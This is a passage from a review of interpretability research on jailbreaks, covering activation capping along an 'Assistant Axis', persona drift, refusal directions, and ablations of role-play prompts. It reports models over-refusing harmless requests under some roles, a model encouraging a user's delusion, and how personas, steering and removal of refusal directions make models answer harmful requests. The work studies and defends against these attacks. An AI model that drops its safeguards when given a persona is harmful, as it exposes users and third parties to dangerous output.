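Constant steering changes all of a model's answers, including the good ones. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls below a threshold on the Assistant Axis:

$$h' = h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. For example, if the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 5, the activation (5, 5) extends 7 along the axis. This is above the threshold, so the formula leaves it unchanged. The activation (1, 3) extends only 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, which is 2 too low, so the formula adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The result is (2.2, 4.6), which extends exactly 5. The "cap" is therefore a minimum, not a maximum. The part of the activation perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

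The researchers calibrated the threshold on 912,000 answers from models, some playing characters and some in their normal state. The 25th percentile gave the best compromise between safety and ability, and it is close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so they capped 8 neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen and 16 out of 80 in Llama.

Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the figure at roughly 50% in its summary. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some.

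A 60% reduction would lower the rate of harmful answers from the original range of 65.3% to 88.5% to between 26% and 35%, still far higher than for the same questions without the characters. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold based on how well they did on these attacks and tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new attacks.

The success of capping doesn't by itself show that the attacks moved the models away from the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues recorded this movement in one conversation. The user told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Qwen was low on the axis from the start and gave out unethical information. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, Qwen's position rose back into the normal range. At that point Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in half of the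 repeated runs, though it had consistently complied with the earlier requests.

The instruction to play the broker was in the conversation the whole time, so if Qwen had simply been obeying it, a few questions about investing should have made no difference. This is only one conversation, and the request that Qwen refused was a different one, but it is a good example of what a persona shift helps explain that instructions alone don't. With capping, Qwen still accepted the broker's role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, so it could evidently play the part without causing harm.

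A model can also be low on the axis without having taken on a new character. Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate axis in each of 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference. In all 30 languages other than English, Qwen's normal state lay below the threshold calibrated on English. By that standard, the model would count as out of character whenever it gave an ordinary answer in Swahili. A prompt about a strange language could conceivably also lower the model's position on the axis without changing its character.

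### An angel is as far away as a demon

To test whether distance from the Assistant predicts harm, Lu and colleagues set up two-turn conversations. The model first answered an unrelated question while playing one of 275 roles, then received a harmful request. Ten first questions per role and 440 harmful requests gave more than a million combinations. The second answer was harmful more often when the first lay further from the Assistant end, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. A straight line therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation (the correlation squared).

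Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further out, only some characters did. For example, an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon is more harmful. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant character makes harmful traits possible.

This fits the persona explanation of the secret-language prompt, in which the role statement weakens GPT-4's usual character and the demonstrations supply a bad one. But nobody measured GPT-4's position on such an axis.

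The evidence also comes entirely from attacks that assign the model a persona, so it's not very surprising that an axis built from personas has some control over the results. A model might decode and answer a request in Morse code while staying at the Assistant end of the axis, but the persona attacks don't test this.

A model may keep much of the Assistant even during role play. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compares three situations in Gemma 3 4B: the normal Assistant, a role the model plays itself, and a story it writes about other characters. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and discards those that only reflect the wording of the prompt. It counts a feature as present in a situation if the feature is at least half as active there as in the situation where it is strongest. At the middle layer, the Assistant shared 44 features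 with the played roles but only 7 with the stories.

Danilov and colleagues describe a played role as the Assistant's core plus other things, such as the role's own style and an immersed state in which the model stops commenting from outside. By strengthening certain features in the middle of a role play, they could bring the Assistant back, and it would explain how it might play the part instead of playing it. Their four roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and they weren't studying jailbreaks. Still, if a malicious role has the same structure, a persona shift immerses the Assistant in a part rather than replacing it. The safety training might then survive in the Assistant's core, which would help to explain why many characters very unlike the Assistant stay harmless.

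### Drift away from the Assistant, and back

A model can also leave the Assistant persona without anyone assigning it a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models mostly stayed within the normal range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from the Assistant when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

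The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. The position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, not on where the model had been before. So a model can leave the Assistant character without a long conversation, and one suitable message can bring it back.

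Drift can be dangerous even when the user hasn't tried to jailbreak the model, as two simulated conversations show. In one, Qwen moved away from the Assistant as it encouraged a user's delusion of having discovered a conscious AI. In the other, Llama failed to recognise that a distressed user was suicidal. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen gave more measured replies and Llama recognised the distress.

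Long coding sessions may be less stable than those short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in 23 frontier models from ten organisations during long sessions as coding agents. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in their manner and in how they described themselves. Shortening the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reset them, but adding a single "anchor" largely restored the assistant's usual manner. The test measured behaviour, not activations, so drift here isn't quite the same as a lower position on the Assistant Axis.

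Characters that users assign drift in the opposite direction. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and wanted help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, in others. At ten points during the conversations, the researchers tested how well the model still played its part and how it responded to safe and unsafe requests.

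The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted help with tasks. The models' style, knowledge and personality scores moved towards those of the same models without a role. At the start, models with a role complied with more unsafe requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. By the end, they refused unsafe requests nearly as often as the models without a role. In the interviews, they also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, so their behaviour didn't fully return to normal.

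The description of the character remained in the system prompt throughout, as the broker's role did in Qwen's conversation. In both cases the model became safer as the character weakened, as one would expect if the character had caused the extra harm. The results also count against Nardo's conjecture that a model rarely recovers once it has turned into a villain, since the Assistant tends to come back, at least for these models and characters. But these conversations contained a lot of harmless material, whereas GPT-4 under the secret-language prompt saw only three unsafe examples before the question, which may have done little to bring the Assistant back.

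### The same persona can be safe or dangerous

Researchers can create a persona by describing it in a prompt or by steering, and the two methods can have opposite effects on safety. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, built 25 personas from the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They created each persona in three ways and tested it on about 380 harmful requests. These are the average shares of unsafe answers:

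| Model | Description in the prompt | Description with harmless examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

The strangest case was a persona that sounds like an ideal assistant, both very conscientious and very agreeable. When Li and colleagues described it to Llama in a prompt, only 3.8% of the answers were unsafe. When they steered Llama towards the same traits, 81.8% were unsafe, even after they had adjusted the steering so that the persona showed about equally strongly under both methods on harmless prompts. For a careless persona, prompting produced more unsafe answers than steering, 41.4% compared with 29.5%.

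Li and colleagues traced part of this to a coincidence in how the model represents traits and refusal. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points partly away from the direction for refusal, so adding it weakens refusal regardless of what conscientiousness means. The effect didn't appear in Gemma, where steering produced between 9.5% and 11.7% unsafe answers whichever persona the researchers chose.

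At the layers most important for safety, the two kinds of prompt produced similar activations in Llama, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92. The similarity between prompting and steering was only 0.11 to 0.20. Steering a model towards a trait therefore puts it in a rather different state from prompting it with a description of that trait, which makes it harder to explain jailbreaks through steering. The same caution applies to the steering experiments with the Assistant Axis.

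Adding five examples of the persona behaving well (the column with harmless examples) cut unsafe answers by about two thirds in Llama and by more than nine tenths in Gemma, but much less in the two Qwen models. Harmless examples also slightly lowered the rate in Llama without a persona, so they probably work partly as a general reminder to be safe. The effect of harmless examples may be one reason GPT-4 gave hardly any unsafe answers when Yuan and colleagues combined the secret language with harmless demonstrations.

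With prompts alone, careless and psychopathic personas were among the most dangerous in all four models, and persona rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.96 between models. That ranking no longer holds when another jailbreak is added, according to Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They prepared attacks against seven open models in their normal state, then reused the same attacks after giving each model a personality in its system prompt.

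In Park and colleagues' experiment, harmful requests without an attack never succeeded, whatever the personality. Li and colleagues got 17.3% from Llama 3.1 8B, a model in both experiments, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because the personalities, requests and judges were different. Park and colleagues used five ordinary personalities and 50 requests from a standard collection, while Li and colleagues included manipulative and psychopathic characters and covered fields such as medicine and finance. An ordinary personality is apparently not enough to make these models comply with a plainly harmful request.

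Leaving the assistant character can greatly raise or lower an attack's success rate. Against Llama 2 7B, a conscientious personality raised the success rate from 2% to 58% for an attack that refines its prompt using the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The same personality added only 4 percentage points for an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, and it did not raise the success rate of a third attack, which evolves jailbreaks written by people. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the most protective personality cut the third attack's success rate from 54% to 2%.

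Everyday roles had similar effects. Park and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B with 15 role prompts that users had shared online. The first attack normally succeeded 14% of the time, but giving the model the role of a philosophy tutor raised this by 50 percentage points, and the role of a performance engineer lowered it by 10. The attacks were unchanged and neither role involves crime, so a role can weaken or strengthen a model's defences without being good or evil.

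This depends partly on the role's meaning and partly on its wording. Park and colleagues had a language model write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt. The personalities stayed in the same order, with the attack's average success rate highest for openness and lowest for agreeableness. But the original agreeable prompt had reduced the attack's success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%, slightly above the 14% baseline.

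## Does refusal depend on the character the model is playing?

A role can make a model easier or harder to jailbreak, but that doesn't explain how the role affects refusal. Refusing might be part of the Assistant character, so that a model playing someone else stops doing it. Or refusal might be a separate mechanism that works whatever character the model is playing, but that some roles disrupt. Researchers can test this by changing the direction for refusal or the direction for a character and measuring the effect on the other. The results suggest that refusal does depend on something like character, although in the clearest experiment the "character" may be little more than a willingness to answer.

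### Losing refusal without changing character

For each of 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate refusal direction at every combination of layer and token position. They tested the candidates on further requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least. Removing this direction at every layer made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, removal cut refusals from 95% to 1% and safe answers from 97% to 15%.

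Llama 3 8B seemed to keep its assistant character after Arditi and colleagues removed its refusal direction. It answered harmless requests almost exactly as before. It could still write out a stock refusal when a user asked for one, so the removal had not simply blocked certain words. It also still described itself as an assistant that refuses harmful requests, although it no longer refused them. When asked which requests in a list it would reject, it picked the harmful ones, though its reasons made little sense. These are only a few examples from one model, but they suggest that a model can lose its refusals without a persona shift.

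Arditi and colleagues also found that the direction was already active in four base models when they processed harmful requests, although base models don't refuse. Post-training apparently connected refusal to something the models could already represent. Arditi and colleagues accept that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### More than one refusal direction

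Later research found that the single direction was only part of the mechanism. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started with a random direction and adjusted it until it had the desired effects. Removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse. They found whole families of such directions:

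$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

The directions $b_i$ are at right angles to each other, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ (not all zero) also controls refusal. If $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), for example, the set of these mixtures contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8), which would need a negative weight. Wollschläger and colleagues call this set a cone, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

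Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one from an activation leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers process the altered activation and may then produce less of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen, so they searched for directions whose strength did not change at any layer when they removed the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together bypassed refusal more often than removing the original direction did. However, they had trained all the directions to produce the same sample answers and refusals, so the mechanisms may vary less than the number of directions suggests.

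*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety-related refusals were relatively similar to each other. Yet steering along any of the directions had much the same effect: the model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with other features affecting the style of the refusal.

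The refusal direction also appears in more than one network design. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens as most language models do. They found a rotation that aligned Llama's activations with Falcon-Mamba's and used it to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba. Removing this direction raised the share of harmful requests that Falcon-Mamba answered unsafely from 10.5% to 44.0%. With a random direction, the share was 9.0%.

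A single measurement of refusal is not enough to tell whether refusal depends on the persona, because a role could weaken one refusal direction without changing the best-known one.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The original refusal direction could have combined recognising harm with deciding to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by reading activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that separates the request from the answer, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the model was about to answer a harmful request, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other accepted requests at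 the second.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at the first position. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

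The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies the request. The second is more ambiguous, because a refusal can also naturally begin with "No". Under the online summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader argued that "No" here is an answer rather than a refusal. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may work in a rather shallow way, by making the model produce refusal words. If so, the model would have said "No" whether or not its classification of the request changed.

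Zhao and colleagues had also noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without the formatting that normally follows the request. This fits the idea that refusal is a trait of the Assistant character, since that formatting signals that the Assistant is about to answer. But a prompt without it is unlike the prompts in safety training, so mismatched generalisation would explain the drop equally well.

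Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal in place. A persona shift might do the same. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that tries to prevent this by tying the two signals together.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether changing a model's persona changes its refusals. They extracted a direction for a "compliant" persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and added it at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also removed the compliant direction, removed a random one, or added the refusal direction. The table gives the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase near the beginning.

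| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant steering at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
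| Same, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |

Compliant steering almost eliminated refusals in Llama and roughly halved them in Qwen, which had refused less often to begin with. But only 42.2% of Llama's steered replies counted as harmful. Another 56.2% were "degenerate", meaning that they contained no refusal phrase and neither of two automated judges called them harmful. Many of these replies were probably incoherent or off topic, but some may have been sensible and safe, since 25.9% of Qwen's replies were "degenerate" even without steering. Both models still answered 50 ordinary questions coherently when steered, so the steering didn't simply break them.

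### What "downstream" means

Zhong and Li describe refusal as having three stages: the model detects harm, builds up a refusal signal, and turns this signal into words. They think the compliant persona acts at the last stage, so the steered model still builds up a refusal signal, but the persona keeps it from affecting the answer.

Their main evidence is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusals, but adding it at layer 22 partly did. If the persona had stopped the model from building up the refusal signal, adding the signal early should have helped. If the persona instead blocks a signal that is already there, it would also block an early addition, but a late one would get past the block.

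This interpretation is reasonable, but adding refusal early seems to have caused other problems. When Zhong and Li added it at layer 14, 95.8% of Llama's replies counted as harmful. Llama-Guard labelled 98.1% unsafe, but the other judge gave an average score of 0.008 out of 1, and by a third measure the replies contained almost no usable harmful information. Llama-Guard labelled a very similar share of Dang and Ngo's collapsed outputs harmful, so the layer-14 replies may also have been broken text.

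When Zhong and Li removed the compliant direction at layer 22, Llama's refusals went back up to 85.9%, but only to 31.9% if they had also added refusal at layer 14. The early addition therefore made Llama refuse less even after they had removed the compliant persona that was supposed to be blocking it. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may also introduce a separate failure, and they rest their argument on the removal experiments instead.

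The strongest removal result, 96.8%, came at layer 20, the same layer where the persona was added, so the return of refusals shows mainly that cancelling the steering cancels its effect. Suppose the compliant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (2, 5). Adding 6 units of compliance gives (8, 5), and removing the direction immediately afterwards gives (0, 5). This erases both the added 6 units and the original 2. Removal at layer 18 could hardly have worked, because it came before the addition.

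Removing the compliant direction at layer 22 is a better test, because by then the model had processed the added persona for two layers. This still restored most refusals. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half, presumably because the effect had spread to other directions. So the compliant direction does seem to carry the effect for a few layers. But Zhong and Li always added it at layer 20, so they can't tell whether a persona that comes from a prompt would act at the same stage.

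The random control also used layer 22, so the right comparison is between 85.9% and 1.6%. That difference is still huge, but the control is weak. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, and a random direction typically accounts for only about 1/64 of an activation's length ($1/\sqrt{4096}$), so removing it changes very little. A fairer control would have removed a component as large as the compliant one.

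Some of the refusals restored by adding refusal at late layers may also not have been real refusals. With refusal added at layers 22 and 24, Llama-Guard labelled 53.7% of Llama's replies unsafe, but only 24.6% counted as harmful replies without a refusal phrase. At least 29% of the replies must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still been labelled unsafe.

### Compliance or character?

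A more basic objection is that the compliant direction's effect on refusal can be explained without a character. Zhong and Li wrote eight instructions that told the model to answer every question fully, and eight that told it to withhold information, evade or refuse. To find the direction, they combined these with 15 questions and subtracted the average activation for the second set from that for the first. Because this contrast already included refusal, it isn't surprising that steering along the direction reduces refusals.

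Zhong and Li's answer is that the compliant direction isn't just the refusal direction in reverse. They measured the cosine similarity between directions at layer 20, where −1 would mean exact opposites:

| Directions compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

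The compliant direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18. Zhong and Li conclude that the steering can't work by directly cancelling the refusal signal, but that depends on how strong the steering is. Adding 10 units of compliance also subtracts 1.8 units of refusal, which could matter if the refusal signal is weak.

Wollschläger and colleagues found directions at right angles to the original refusal direction that also control refusal. The compliant direction could be one of these with its sign reversed, in which case it would differ from the original refusal direction but still have nothing to do with character.

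Zhong and Li found some support for the persona interpretation when they used the same method to extract directions for eight other traits, such as hostile and patient, or arrogant and diplomatic. Steering with opposite traits had roughly opposite effects on how hostile and how emotionally attentive the answers were, so the method can capture dispositions. But they didn't report whether steering with these traits changed refusal. That would have been a more useful test, because a trait like patience has no direct bearing on whether to answer harmful questions. Even then, a fall in refusals might come from a coincidence in the geometry of the directions rather than from the trait itself, as it partly did when Li and colleagues steered Llama towards conscientiousness.

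The compliant direction is also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis and tilts very slightly towards the Assistant end, so a model can become more compliant without moving away from its default character on that axis. "Persona shift" may cover at least two changes. A model can stop being the Assistant and take on another character, such as a demon, or it can remain recognisably the Assistant but answer everything. If the secret-language prompt had the second effect, measuring only along the Assistant Axis could miss it.

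According to the last row of the table, refusal has little to do with the Assistant Axis. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that steering models towards the Assistant mostly made their answers harmless without making them refuse.

### What a role-play prompt adds

Zhong and Li added a persona artificially, but Bosco and Srinivasan measured what an actual role-play jailbreak does to activations. They compared harmful requests with and without the role-play text around them, and called the difference the persona direction. In Falcon-Mamba its cosine similarity with refusal was −0.30, so the role play had added something other than a simple loss of refusal. They then tried to stop the attack by strengthening refusal, suppressing the persona direction, or both. They also tested a stronger attack, which uses a Machiavellian character, on the model Mistral 7B. These are the attack success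 rates:

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba, role play | Mistral 7B, Machiavellian character |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

If the effects of the two interventions had been independent and additive, combining them would have left success rates of 36.0% and 76.0%. The actual rates were much lower, especially in Mistral. Neither the loss of refusal nor the persona can explain these attacks by itself.

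When Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened only refusal in Falcon-Mamba, at several layers at once, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer like those in refusals, compared with 13 before. In 28 of those 169, the model then clearly complied. Bosco and Srinivasan think that the character described in the prompt pulls the answer back towards compliance as the model writes. A persona may therefore continue to affect the answer after the first few words, and a measurement taken just before the answer begins would miss that part of its effect.

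Suppressing the persona direction alone did almost nothing, whereas removing the compliant direction in Zhong and Li's experiment restored most refusals. If a role-play prompt merely held back a refusal that was otherwise ready, taking away the persona should have released it. These role-play prompts apparently weakened refusal in some other way too. (The "persona direction" may also represent more than a persona, since it includes whatever else the added text changed, such as the length of the prompt and its instructions.)

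The relation between persona and refusal also depends on where researchers measure it. Bosco and Srinivasan measured both what each layer adds and the running total up to that layer. In the running totals of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, the persona direction was similar to the refusal direction, with cosines between +0.52 and +0.76. In what a layer's attention part adds, which carries information from earlier tokens, the cosines were between −0.11 and +0.17. When they took the directions from Mistral's running total, the combined intervention failed and the Machiavellian attack succeeded every time. Removing the persona direction there also cancelled the push towards refusal.

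In the same Llama model, the direction for a compliant persona points slightly against refusal, while the direction for a role-play persona points strongly towards it. The two directions must therefore differ, which is another reason to doubt that "persona" names one thing inside a model. The positive figure might arise because Llama has learned to associate role-play jailbreaks with refusal, so the text of the jailbreak itself raises the refusal signal.

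The combined intervention did not work in the same way in two other models, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. On Mistral, it lowered the success rate of the ordinary role-play attack only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

### The model's picture of the user

Refusal might also depend on the kind of person the model takes the user to be. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama 2 13B in *Who's asking?*. The model refused all the plainly worded harmful requests in their collection, so they had another language model reword the requests to sound less suspicious. Llama 2 then answered, or began to answer, 39% of a test set of 100.

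Ghandeharioun and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about traits such as altruism or selfishness to find a direction in the model's activations for each kind of user. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user at layer 13 raised the response rate from 39% to 52%, while subtracting a direction for refusal raised it only to about 42%. They conclude that changing how the model represents the user bypasses its safeguards more effectively than trying to change refusal directly.

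That comparison probably reflects Ghandeharioun and colleagues' choice of refusal direction more than refusal itself. They made the direction from multiple-choice answers, and Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which such directions changed refusals in multiple-choice tests but not in longer answers. The direction that Arditi and colleagues used eliminated nearly all refusals. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiment, the selfish-user direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal direction, so the two interventions weren't very different. Some of that similarity may come from the shared question format, since both directions led to the answer "Yes".

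Still, the researchers had separate evidence that the steering changed how the model interpreted requests. They took activations from a harmful request and inserted them into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. After they subtracted the selfish-user direction, the explanations became more innocent. For example, the model explained a request for misinformation as an attempt to encourage critical thinking. It also gave more probability to "good", relative to "bad", as a description of the user's motives.

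Describing the user in words worked less well. Of the statements in which users presented themselves as good people, only those about curiosity made the model significantly more willing to answer. Most of the statements about bad traits made it less willing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model gives users' praise of themselves less weight than their admissions of bad traits.

They also found some support for refusal taking shape late in the network. When they produced the first word of the answer directly from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining ones, the model sometimes answered requests that it normally refused. The response rate was 55% when a request counted as answered if any of 13 layers worked. With the best single layer it was only 40%, compared with the normal 39%, so much of the increase may come from having 13 tries at each request.

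A model might answer a dangerous question because of the user's character rather than its own. An unchanged Assistant might answer because it takes the question to be innocent. The harmfulness direction could help distinguish this from a persona shift, because the harm signal should be weaker if the model has misread the request.

The simplest version of this alternative looks unlikely for the secret-language prompt. In the Crimes domain, the demonstrations showed a user who had already asked three questions about crime, which should have made the user look worse and GPT-4 more likely to refuse. The role statement might have changed how GPT-4 interpreted those questions, perhaps by making the conversation look like a game, but nobody has measured what GPT-4 inferred about the user under this prompt.

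## Which parts of a role-play prompt remove the refusal?

A role-play prompt usually gives the model a character, a situation and a set of instructions. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested these parts separately in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. Naming a character did less to remove the refusal than either of the other parts, though by some measures the gap was small.

### Taking the prompts apart

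Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts, each giving the model a respectable profession, such as analyst or military officer. Each prompt had three parts besides the request. The persona gave the model an identity and an assignment. The scenario introduced the request as part of a situation. The closing instructions followed the request and set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Including or omitting each part gave eight versions, one of which was only the request. The request was readable in every version.

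The harmful requests came from two standard public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each one, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same format. A question about breaking into a house might become one about choosing a better lock. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, and switched off Qwen3's written reasoning for most tests.

Without role play, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection of requests. With the complete role-play prompts, they refused 0% to 10.4%, averaged over the four prompts. The 41.0% figure, for Gemma on HarmBench, is probably too low because refusals were counted by matching answers against a list of refusal phrases. In a later test on about half of the requests, a language model judged Gemma's answers and counted 67.4% as refusals.

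In this comparison, the system message also differed for every model except Gemma. The plain requests came with a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts did not. Some of the drop in refusals could therefore come from removing a reminder of the Assistant persona. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since Gemma had no system message in either condition and its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. Refusals also fell just as far in the test of the separate parts, which kept the system message the same throughout.

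### The harm signal fades before the answer begins

Inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues compared activations at two places: over the words of the request, and over the formatting tokens that introduce the answer. At each place they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They did this without role play, which gave a reference $r$, and with it, which gave $\delta$. They then calculated how much of the reference survived:

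$$\rho = \frac{\delta\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

(The original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A score of 1 means the difference between harmful and harmless requests is as strong as usual along the reference, and 0 means there is no difference along it. Suppose the reference is (3, 4), so $\|r\|^2$ is 25. If the difference under role play is (1, 4), the score is (3 + 16)/25 = 0.76. If it is (1, 0), the score is 3/25 = 0.12.

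The real scores were close to these. On AdvBench, for requests that a model refused in plain form but not under role play, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. For requests that the model still refused under role play, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. These figures are averages over the last quarter of the layers in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has no figure for requests it still refused, because role play removed all of its refusals.

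The score at the request was nearly the same whether the model went on to answer or refuse. In Llama it was 0.80 when the model answered and 0.83 when it refused, while in Gemma it was slightly higher when the model answered. The models therefore don't seem to have answered because the role play stopped them from recognizing the harm. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks weaken refusal more than they weaken the recognition of harm. Chowdhury and colleagues call the pattern "safety-relay attenuation", although they haven't identified any mechanism that relays the signal.

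The signal at the request is strong partly because each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. Closing instructions that follow the request cannot change the activations over it, so only the persona and the scenario could have weakened the signal there.

The weak signal at the start of the answer is also somewhat circular as evidence. Without role play, the model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one, but when role play succeeds, it is about to answer both. If the activations at that point reflect what the model is about to do, the difference between those for the harmful and harmless requests must shrink whenever refusal fails, whatever the cause.

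Changing the activations gives better evidence that they affect refusal. When the researchers restored the missing difference at a single layer in Llama, the model refused every AdvBench request in the group where role play had succeeded. When they removed the corresponding part from plain harmful requests, up to 96.8% of the most affected model's answers were no longer refusals. These are the best results from many layers and strengths, and the researchers tested the changes on the same requests they had used to construct them. The results were less consistent in Qwen3, where restoring the difference brought back nearly all refusals under two of the prompts but almost none under the military one, though the researchers tried only one strength.

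### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

On average across the four models, adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by 53.7 percentage points. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

These figures make the persona look weaker than it was. The scenario and the closing instructions were each the second part to go in, whereas the persona was the third, when most answers were already harmful. The results for all eight versions, averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, allow a fairer comparison:

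| Parts in the prompt | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
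| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

As with the secret-language prompt, each part had little effect alone. The persona by itself raised the rate of harmful answers by only 3.8 percentage points, but adding it to the scenario raised the rate by 31.2 points. Adding either the persona or the closing instructions to the scenario lowered the refusal rate from 64.0% to just under 24%.

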